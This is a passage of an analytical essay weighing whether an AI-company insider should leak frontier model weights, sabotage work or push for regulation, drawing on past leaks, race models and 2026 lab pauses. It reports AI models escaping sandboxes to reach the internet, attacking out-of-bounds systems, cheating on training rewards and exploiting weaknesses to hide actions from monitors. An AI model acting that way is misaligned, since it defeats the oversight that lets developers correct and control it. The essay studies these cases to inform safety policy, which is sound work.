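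Some other gangs used the code, as observers had feared. A hacking group called NB65 adapted it within weeks to attack Russian organisations, which the leaker may have welcomed. In early 2023 LockBit, one of Conti's main rivals, offered its customers a version of its ransomware based on Conti's. Neither group needed the code to enter the business, and even the newer version was more than a year old when it leaked, so the leak probably did only modest extra harm, much less than EternalBlue did. But the code gave defenders little that the chats hadn't, apart from a chance to study how the ransomware worked.

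### Evidence and tools within one leak

Fisher and the Conti leaker both wanted to expose and damage an organisation, and in both cases most of the exposure came from the documents. Citizen Lab could have confirmed Hacking Team's client list from the emails alone, and investigators could have followed Conti's money without its source code. But other people used the leaked exploits and code to carry out attacks. Both leakers could have left these out and still achieved most of what they wanted.

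The leak did have two real benefits for the people Fisher wanted to protect. It forced Adobe to fix Flash flaws that Hacking Team and its clients could otherwise have kept using in secret. Symantec's *Third Adobe Flash zero-day exploit (CVE-2015-5123) leaked* (2015) records that Adobe patched the first within three days and the other two on 14 July. Publishing the spyware also let antivirus companies detect it on the computers of people Hacking Team's clients were watching.

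But Fisher could have sent the exploits to Adobe and the spyware to antivirus companies without giving either to criminals. Microsoft asks researchers to report flaws in its products privately, so that it can protect customers before attackers learn the method. A company under no public pressure may take much longer than three days to fix a flaw, but a leaker who distrusts the company can set a deadline, or announce that a flaw exists without publishing the exploit.

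An insider at an AI developer can likewise pass on test results and messages, which a legislator can read, without passing on the weights. The weights are poor evidence by themselves because somebody has to run the model and test it to learn what it can do.

### Patches, hardware and other differences

An exploit depends on a particular flaw, so it stops working on any computer that installs a patch for that flaw. In F-Secure's data, attacks with the first Flash exploit began to fall about two days after Adobe released its patch. Attacks then rose again because criminals had switched to a second leaked exploit, which had no patch yet. A leaked model that is good at hacking could keep producing new exploits. Defenders could patch each flaw it found, but no single update would make the model useless. There may be nothing to patch when misuse doesn't rely on a software flaw, as with fraud or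 help with a biological weapon.

Antivirus software would also be less useful against a leaked model. Antivirus programs stopped much of Hacking Team's spyware because it had to run on the victim's computer, where they could recognise it. A leaked model runs on the attacker's machines, so the victim sees only its output, such as an email or a new piece of malicious code, and that can be different each time.

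Other differences make a model leak less dangerous, at least at first. Exploits are small files that run on ordinary computers, while a frontier model needs costly specialised chips. Criminals could use the Flash exploit within a day because their kits already accepted new exploits. Few criminals have a comparable system ready to use a leaked model, so the first attacks would probably take longer than a day and involve fewer people.

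These three leaks are also famous partly because of what followed them. Many leaked tools have probably done little harm, as was the case with most of the Shadow Brokers' twelve Microsoft exploits, so it would be a mistake to treat WannaCry as typical. An insider who leaked a model would not know in advance whether the effects would be more like those of EternalBlue or those of the firmware code, which attackers hardly used for four years.

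## How a leak changes the race between developers

A leaked frontier model would reach every company that competes with its developer. Criminals and spies would mostly want to use it, as they used the leaked exploits, but competitors would also want to build a better model with its help. Whether the leak would gain an insider time before dangerous systems exist depends largely on how that help would affect the race.

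### How a lead pays for caution

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

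How much risk a team will take to win depends on how much it minds losing. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if any team wins and causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let *D* be the leader's margin in capability. Capability and safety share one scale, so with a margin of 0.4 the leader can be up to 0.4 safer than the follower and still finish first. Once the leader has chosen a safety level *s*, the follower has two options:

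- It can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then expects about *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is the better option when

*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

As long as the leader's safety is above *D*/*e*, the follower gains by overtaking, and the leader has to cut its own safety to get back in front. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches *D*/*e*, because the follower would then have to take more risk than winning is worth. If *D*/*e* is greater than 1, the follower never has a reason to overtake, and the leader can take every precaution. Therefore

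leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with *D* as the gap between the top two. Two teams could also get stuck at a lower level of safety, so *D*/*e* is the safest possible result of the race.

With *e* at 0.5 and a margin of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If a leak cuts the margin to 0.1, safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Other values give the following chances of disaster:

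| Leader's margin *D* | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Nobody has measured *D* or *e* for a real developer, so these percentages are only illustrations. The more useful result is that a leader becomes less careful as its margin shrinks, unless the margin stays larger than *e*, in which case the leader remains fully safe.

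A leak could also bring new teams into the race. In the full model, each team draws its capability at random between 0 and an upper limit, μ. If μ equals *e* and everyone's capability is public, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability.

Competitors could also test a leaked model and learn how far ahead its developer was. The effect of that knowledge is harder to predict. With two teams, and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if every team knows all capabilities. In this example, a leak that made a secret capability public would make the race slightly safer. With greater enmity and larger differences in capability, it would make the race more dangerous.

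### What later models change

*Racing to the Precipice* models the race as a single choice by each team. *To regulate or not* (2019) models it over many rounds, in which safe developers spend resources on precautions and unsafe ones skip them and move faster. If a disaster occurs in this second model, the unsafe developer loses its gains and its rivals are unharmed. That may fit a faulty product that ruins its maker, and if all AI risks were like that, helping careless competitors would matter much less. But an insider who fears a catastrophe is worried about harm that everyone would share.

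Some newer models of the race keep the shared risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), in which splitting the industry's resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. This supports the worry about extra contenders. In another, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms decide how fast to advance when a disaster would hurt both. They may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities. A leak would expose one hidden AI model, which might help for a while, but the recipients could then improve their copies in private, and their rivals would again have to guess how capable those copies were.

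Experimental evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race with safe and unsafe options. The experiment tested whether they responded more to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. Players who fell behind turned to the unsafe option.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that is far enough behind has no reason to take risks, and the danger comes from a close rival. If people who are far behind are in fact the most reckless, helping them catch up could make them more careful, which would weaken the argument against a leak. But the leader might react badly to losing its margin, and the players in a simplified game, who had no shareholders or government to answer to, may not behave as real developers would.

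### What a rival gains for its next model

In the race model, *D* measures how good a team is at building the winning AI. A team has already built the leaked model, so the weights reduce *D* only if they help a rival build the next one.

Leaked weights do not include the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, is the most thorough account of these. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance. A leaked file is one finished model, whereas someone who obtains a new training method can use it on every model they build afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers.

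One of the study's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A company that had learned the method before its inventors published it could have made each of its later models more useful, though it would not have received a working model. Such knowledge is found in code, documents and people's heads, and a file of weights contains little of it.

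Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a model's weights can reveal a few of the innovations behind it. Banerjee thinks they reveal the architecture and not much else, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. In that case, a thief might get secrets by asking the model for them. One of his readers doubted that developers put such material in the training data. Either way, a rival would still have to work out most of the training process for itself.

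A rival would probably gain more by using the model to automate its own AI research, which Maheshwari and colleagues list among the harms of losing control of weights. They also expect companies to become reluctant to sell models that speed up research, because competitors could use them. If so, a rival could get the models most useful to it only through a leak.

Some of these models may already be close to the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) for AI that automates or dramatically accelerates AI research. A doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI would be enough to cross it. In a filing for a sale of shares, quoted by the newsletter thezvi in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of such acceleration.

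Suppose a developer is six months of work ahead of a competitor and has an unreleased model that doubles its rate of progress. Over the next six months it does twelve months' worth of work, while the competitor does six. Its lead grows to twelve months of work, which the competitor would need a year to make up at its normal speed. Now suppose the weights leak at the start and the competitor also doubles its rate. After six months the competitor is still six months of work behind, but it can do that work in three. The leak has cut the developer's lead from a year to three months, although the competitor has learned none of the developer's methods.

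That example makes assumptions that favor the competitor. Anthropic's policy points out that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress, since researchers also need computing power for experiments. A competitor with fewer chips could run fewer copies of the model and test fewer of the ideas they produced. It might also gain less from the leak because its own model was already nearly as good.

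A leak might do little for the developer's closest rival. The competitors with the most to gain would be those further behind that have plenty of chips and engineers. An American company that built on a competitor's leaked weights would also risk a lawsuit, which might not worry a company abroad or a government working in secret. A leak could therefore narrow the American lead over China while leaving the gap between the two leading American companies much as it was.

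### How a lead enters decisions to slow down

A developer's lead matters for safety if the developer might use it to slow down. At least one leading company has made its willingness to pause depend on its competitors. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with a weaker commitment that ties a pause to Anthropic having a significant lead. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

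*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains why the company changed its policy. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic called its April changes to the policy's text minor. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, still contains the central argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also says Anthropic will try to follow its stricter industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

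Under this policy, Anthropic can hold back because it is well ahead, or because it trusts other developers to hold back too. A leak of its weights would shrink its lead and increase the number of developers it had to trust.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from 2026 models, so he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He wants democratic countries to slow down together without giving up the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants stronger protection against model theft.

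Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so the lead is already shorter than the time Amodei wants. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

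Lifland believes that no realistic lead is long enough to solve the problem, so a leak could not prevent a solution by shortening the lead. It could still do harm by leaving less time for the talks and forcing a faster pace if they failed.

In late November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added a proposal for a law that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates, with great uncertainty, that a wait of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If the weights leaked on the first day of the wait, a foreign competitor could start using the model for research while the developer that followed the law was still waiting.

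Anthropic said at the same time that it would try a 14-day wait and hold back its latest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei presented these steps as a way to encourage other companies, and suggested that Anthropic would not let competitors overtake it. The company's shares nevertheless rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost it much.

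OpenAI's record only loosely supports the idea that a lead gives a developer time to be cautious. The company had few close rivals when it took six months to prepare GPT-4. It had more when it released GPT-5, and Maheshwari and colleagues report that outside testers had three weeks with that model. But that figure covers only one outside group, and OpenAI may have tested the model internally for longer. Companies may also have learned to test faster. We therefore can't conclude from these two figures that competition shortened the work.

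### Whether level rivals would be more careful

An insider may doubt that the leader would use its lead for safety. The race model assumes it would, because a team that no rival can overtake gains nothing more from speed. But a real company that releases a model sooner also earns money from it sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to hurry into impatience for the benefits, disregard for the risk to others, and competition for the prize. A larger lead reduces only the pressure from competition.

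Anthropic's policy is also inconclusive, because it is voluntary and the company itself judges whether its lead is significant. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If the leader mostly uses its advantage to go faster, a leak that shrinks that advantage does little harm to safety and may even avert the danger of a single developer winning the race.

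A different argument for a leak is that evenly matched rivals have more reason to agree on limits. Suppose the two teams in the race model, with *e* at 0.5, could sign an agreement to take every precaution. The leader would still win, without the risk of disaster.

| | *D* = 0.4 | *D* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected payoff without an agreement | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Leader's payoff with one | 1 | 1 |
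| Follower's expected payoff without an agreement | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Follower's payoff with one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What the follower gains by secretly breaking it | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With the smaller margin, both teams have far more to gain from the agreement. This is the strongest reason to think that a leak could push developers towards one. But the last row shows that the follower also has more to gain from cheating. Its expected payoff under the agreement is 1 − *e*, or 0.5. If it secretly cuts its safety by slightly more than *D*, it wins, and its expected payoff is about 1 − *D*, which is 0.6 when the margin is 0.4 and 0.9 when the margin is 0.1. A close follower can win with a small cut, which is harder for the other team to detect.

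An agreement between evenly matched developers depends on inspection. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company for this reason, and a leak would not put them there. It would also give the model to people who would never join an agreement. Two governments might be able to inspect a handful of large developers, but they would find it much harder to check everyone who had downloaded the model and had enough chips to improve it.

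Rivals could also make the race safer by caring less about who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the race model a promise by developers to share extremely large profits. A developer that would get a share even if it lost has less reason to take risks, so the promise has much the same effect as lowering *e*. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

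A leak also shares technology, but against the developer's will, and the developer or its government might suspect a rival of arranging it. If the margin fell from 0.4 to 0.1, enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.125 to bring the chance of disaster back to 20%. A leak that caused accusations of espionage would be more likely to raise enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing already encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

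A leak would make the race safer only if the leader was wasting its lead and its rivals responded to the narrower gap by agreeing to limits they could check, before anyone used the leaked model to get ahead. It would make the race more dangerous if the leader was using some of its lead for safety and the weights helped a serious competitor build its next model.

An insider may know from experience how long the company tested its last few models, whether it postponed a release when the results were bad, and what managers said when a competitor was close to catching up. They will know much less about what a competitor or a foreign government would do with the weights, and the case for a leak depends on those reactions.

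## How actions that only delay a project differ from a leak

A leak helps every developer that can use the weights and slows only its victim, which may lose some time dealing with the consequences. An insider who mainly wants more time before dangerous systems exist could instead consider delay-oriented disruption, any action that slows a project without giving its capability to anyone else. The term covers resignations and court orders as well as crimes.

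AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability appear, in one country or worldwide. Any delay can be judged by whether it changes that timing. If a laboratory stops work for a month but dangerous systems still arrive on the same date, the insider has gained no time.

### From refusing work to sabotage

Refusing a task is the mildest form of delay. The company will usually give the task to someone else and lose a few days at most, unless very few people can do it. Resigning deprives the company of the employee's skills for good, but it also means one less critic in later internal arguments. By August 2026 OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its former head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither could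 then argue from inside the company for a longer pause, whatever their reasons for leaving.

A group of employees is harder for a company to work around than one employee. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. The protest led Google to let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

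A court or regulator can stop a company when its staff can't persuade it to stop, and a rule that binds every competitor gives none of them an advantage. But an order stops only the activities it covers. The American order of June 2026 cut off users' access to Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic could keep developing models.

Employees can generally refuse work, resign or join a lawful strike, though they may lose pay, shares or their jobs. Deliberately damaging a project is a crime, even when the person doing it wants to prevent a disaster.

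### Four differences

| | Delay | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains the capability | Nobody, though a rival may move into first place | Anyone with the weights and enough hardware |
| Whether anyone can correct a mistake | Work can usually resume, but the lost time is gone | Nobody can recall the copies |
| How long the effect lasts | Until the developer or a rival makes up the time | The copies remain, and the head start lasts until other models catch up |
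| Which aims it serves | More time and, until the model arrives, fewer capable attackers | Possibly oversight and an end to a monopoly |

The second row holds best for a pause that the developer controls. The developer can restart if new evidence shows that the fear was mistaken, so a pause preserves the option value that a leak destroys. But a needless delay still does irreparable harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. He still wants slower progress, but his example shows how people could die because of a wasted year of medical research.

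A delay is also worth little if nobody uses it. Axios reports that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting a fixed number of weeks. If researchers learn nothing during a three-month stop and legislators do nothing, the same danger arrives three months later.

Delay does little for two of the insider's four aims, informing the public and breaking a monopoly. The public learns nothing from a delay unless someone explains the reason for it, and legislators learn nothing if the company pauses quietly. A short delay leaves the leading company ahead, and a long one may let a different company take its place.

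### A leader six months ahead

Suppose the leading developer would finish a dangerous model today, and its nearest rival would finish an equally capable one in six months. The following table shows when each would have such a model, in months from today.

| Event | Leader | Rival | Delay to the first such model | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 0 | 6 | None | Leader, by 6 months |
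| Leader stops for 3 months | 3 | 6 | 3 months | Leader, by 3 months |
| Leader stops for 9 months | 9 | 6 | 6 months | Rival, by 3 months |
| Leader's finished weights leak today | 0 | 0 at the earliest | None | Possibly nobody |

For a stop of *t* months and a lead of *L* months, the delay to the frontier is

delay = the smaller of *t* and *L*.

After six months, every further month of stopping puts the leader further behind without delaying the first dangerous model. The insider then has to ask whether the rival is more careful than the leader. Even the three-month stop uses up half of the lead that gives the leader time to take precautions.

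The leak advances the rival by up to six months. The gain is smaller if the rival needs time to get the model running, and larger for a developer that was further behind.

The release of the first version of Claude was similar to the nine-month case. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Claude came out in March 2023, so without the delay it would have appeared in about September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On those dates, Anthropic's decision delayed the public's first chatbot of this kind by two or three months, and the remaining months delayed only Claude.

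If the rival also pauses, for *r* months, the delay becomes the smaller of *t* and *L* + *r*. A nine-month pause by the leader and a three-month pause by the rival would then delay the first dangerous model by the full nine months. An article from Fudan University describes a report that favours a joint, verifiable pause of this kind by well-resourced laboratories in several countries.

The simple formula also assumes that all work stops and that the rival's timetable is fixed. If a third of the useful work continues during a three-month stop, the real delay is only two months. A rival that copies the leader's public models would slow down somewhat when the leader stopped releasing them, which would push the limit above six months. A rival that saw a chance to win might raise more money and work faster, which would bring the limit below six months.

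### What developers' pauses cost in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Anthropic's latest delay affected pretraining, the long first stage.

| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
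| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its unreleased model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. It did report that monitoring a model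 now takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the model itself, though the share varies widely.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In OpenAI's own test of whether models without their usual safeguards would attack out-of-bounds systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, so the result doesn't show how much the pause contributed.

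In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted work on its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The pause achieved a lot for its length. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found several ways onto the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it restarted training. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses.

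The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the public learned of the restart only on 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

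Anthropic used its summer pause to build a system that spots models probing or escaping their test environments. Most of the paused work had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), though some high-risk training was still waiting for review. The company had spent about a month in the spring repairing its reinforcement learning tasks, and froze all changes to them during that time. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, such as ways for a model to earn a reward by cheating. Separately, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

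Neither company stopped altogether. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* says that Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning was probably much more expensive than its pause in hacking tests, and that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 while OpenAI was preparing to release Astra. Because the two leading companies happened to slow down at around the same time, neither could gain as much from the other's pause as it would have if it had not slowed down itself. But they had not agreed to slow down, and other developers were free to continue.

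The pretraining delay is the largest of these pauses and the hardest to assess. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start from November until at least January to address safety and security concerns. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), smaller-scale research continued and will make up part of the lost time. The new model may therefore arrive less than six weeks late. Anthropic has also said it will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

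Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. It accepts that the company probably did move something, because its share prospectus mentioned the delay in October and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It adds that index funds had to buy Anthropic's shares on the day the delay became news, so the rise in the share price that day is weak evidence that investors thought the pause would cost the company little.

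An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, but it is the closest thing to a public figure for the loss from one of these delays.

These companies themselves decided what to stop and when to restart, and most of their staff knew why. They could keep safety research running, and OpenAI moved its safety work to the new, more secure systems first. An outsider who forces a delay on a project has much less control over what stops and how the people running the project respond.

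### Stuxnet and Osirak

The best-known attempts to delay a project targeted nuclear programmes. Stuxnet, malicious software that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

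Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program differ widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government doubted this. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) found that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew while Stuxnet was supposedly destroying its centrifuges. She argued that the attack may have helped Iran in the end by exposing weaknesses that its engineers could fix. Officials who had backed the operation had reason to overstate its success, and nobody knows how fast Iran would have progressed without it.

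Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. Within weeks of its discovery in 2010, criminals were using one of the Windows flaws it had exploited. The operation gave other attackers a new technique, though it didn't give anyone Iran's ability to enrich uranium.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq could no longer hope to make plutonium for a bomb in that reactor. But Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, found that the raid also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who worked on the programme and later defected, claimed that its staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Former colleagues have disputed much of his testimony, so these figures may be too high.

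The secret programme was inefficient and had to enrich uranium, a slower route than making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer nevertheless concluded that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later, when the Gulf War and later inspections ended the effort. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq might have built a bomb sooner with the reactor. She answers that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert material from Osirak unnoticed, whereas they couldn't see the work Iraq did after the raid.

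Unlike a government at war, an AI company might respond to an attack by becoming more careful. But it could also hide more of its work and spend more to catch up, with support from a government that saw the attack as a threat to national security. Employees who had raised safety concerns would be obvious suspects and might lose the access they needed to notice the next danger.

Sabotage would still spread less capability than a leak, but that does not justify it. Sabotage is a crime, it can endanger people, and it can provoke the effort it was meant to stop. A saboteur acting on private judgement is also as exposed to the unilateralist's curse as a leaker. Refusing work, resigning and asking a regulator to intervene don't spread the capability either, and they let other people question the insider's judgement before a mistake does much harm.

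## Whether a leak could force regulation

Many people who want to delay dangerous AI systems want legislators to use the extra time to pass new rules. An insider might hope that a leak would push legislators to act. The best argument for this is that officials do little until something goes wrong, so although a leak would do harm, it is better for that harm to come soon, while models are too weak to do the worst damage.

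### Why an insider might give up on warnings

An insider has some reason to doubt that warnings work. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives ignored them, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

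Complaints of this kind predate ChatGPT. A syndicated report on NDTV cites five people who said staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security. Some staff came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

Officials can discount an employee's warnings because the employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, and few legislators can judge a test report for themselves. A leaked model would be harder to dismiss, because anyone with enough hardware could run it and publish the results.

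Suppose a leak today would do 1 unit of harm, and a later, stronger model would do 100 units unless good regulation prevented it. The leak then reduces expected harm overall if it raises the chance of good regulation by more than one percentage point, which sounds easy to achieve.

### From the leak to a law

The leak succeeds only if people in power pay attention, they pass a law, the law is a good one, and it takes effect before the stronger model does its damage. The chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given the ones before it. The insider should also compare the leak with disclosing evidence, which might lead to the same law. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a leak attracts more attention than evidence does, and the other steps are equally likely in both cases.

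| Step | After a leak | After disclosure of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People in power pay attention | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| They pass a law | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The law is a good one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It takes effect in time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The leak is worth 0.09 × 100 − 1 = 8, and disclosing the evidence is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6, assuming disclosure does no harm. The leak is slightly better on these figures. It becomes the worse choice if it does more than 3 units of harm, or if the law that follows prevents less than about 78 of the 100 units, perhaps because the leak has helped developers in other countries build dangerous models that the law doesn't cover. There is also a 91% chance that the leak does its harm and no good law arrives in time.

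The first two steps also depend on the harm the leak causes. Leaked weights alarm few people until someone does something frightening with them. The insider therefore needs a model dangerous enough to alarm Congress but safe enough that strangers would do almost no harm with it, and may not be able to tell beforehand whether a given model meets both conditions.

### What followed the LLaMA leak

The LLaMA leak of March 2023 is the best available test, because it involved a leading company's model and drew a response from Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), the senior senators on a subcommittee studying AI, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June, 95 days after the torrent appeared. They gave him nine days to answer nine questions, including what risk assessments Meta had done, how many researchers it had approved, and whether it had considered letting researchers use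 the model on Meta's own servers.

The senators blamed Meta, saying it should have known the model would spread. They also recognised that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they understood that they could not undo the release, and wrote that open models like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors".

Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Six weeks after the Senate letter, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

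On the day after the letter, Hawley announced principles for future legislation, one of which would require companies working on generative models to get a licence (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation*). The leak probably didn't prompt this proposal. The two senators had already held a hearing in May at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with calls for a new regulatory agency, and ChatGPT had made AI a political subject before most legislators had heard of LLaMA.

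Congress never passed the licensing requirement. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked for a study of models with published weights, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended monitoring them but not restricting them for now.

LLaMA was a weak model that did little visible harm, so the leak of a more dangerous one might well have more effect on regulation. But a leak that passes without a disaster can also reassure people. Anyone who opposed restrictions on open weights after 2023 could point out that the LLaMA files were widely available and no disaster had followed.

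The letter also suggests what kind of law a leak might produce. Five of its nine questions were about who could get Meta's models and how Meta handled their spread. Legislators reacting to a leak will want to prevent more leaks. They might require tighter security and limit how many people can access the weights, which would help prevent theft, but the public would learn nothing more about what the models can do.

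### What followed when only information came out

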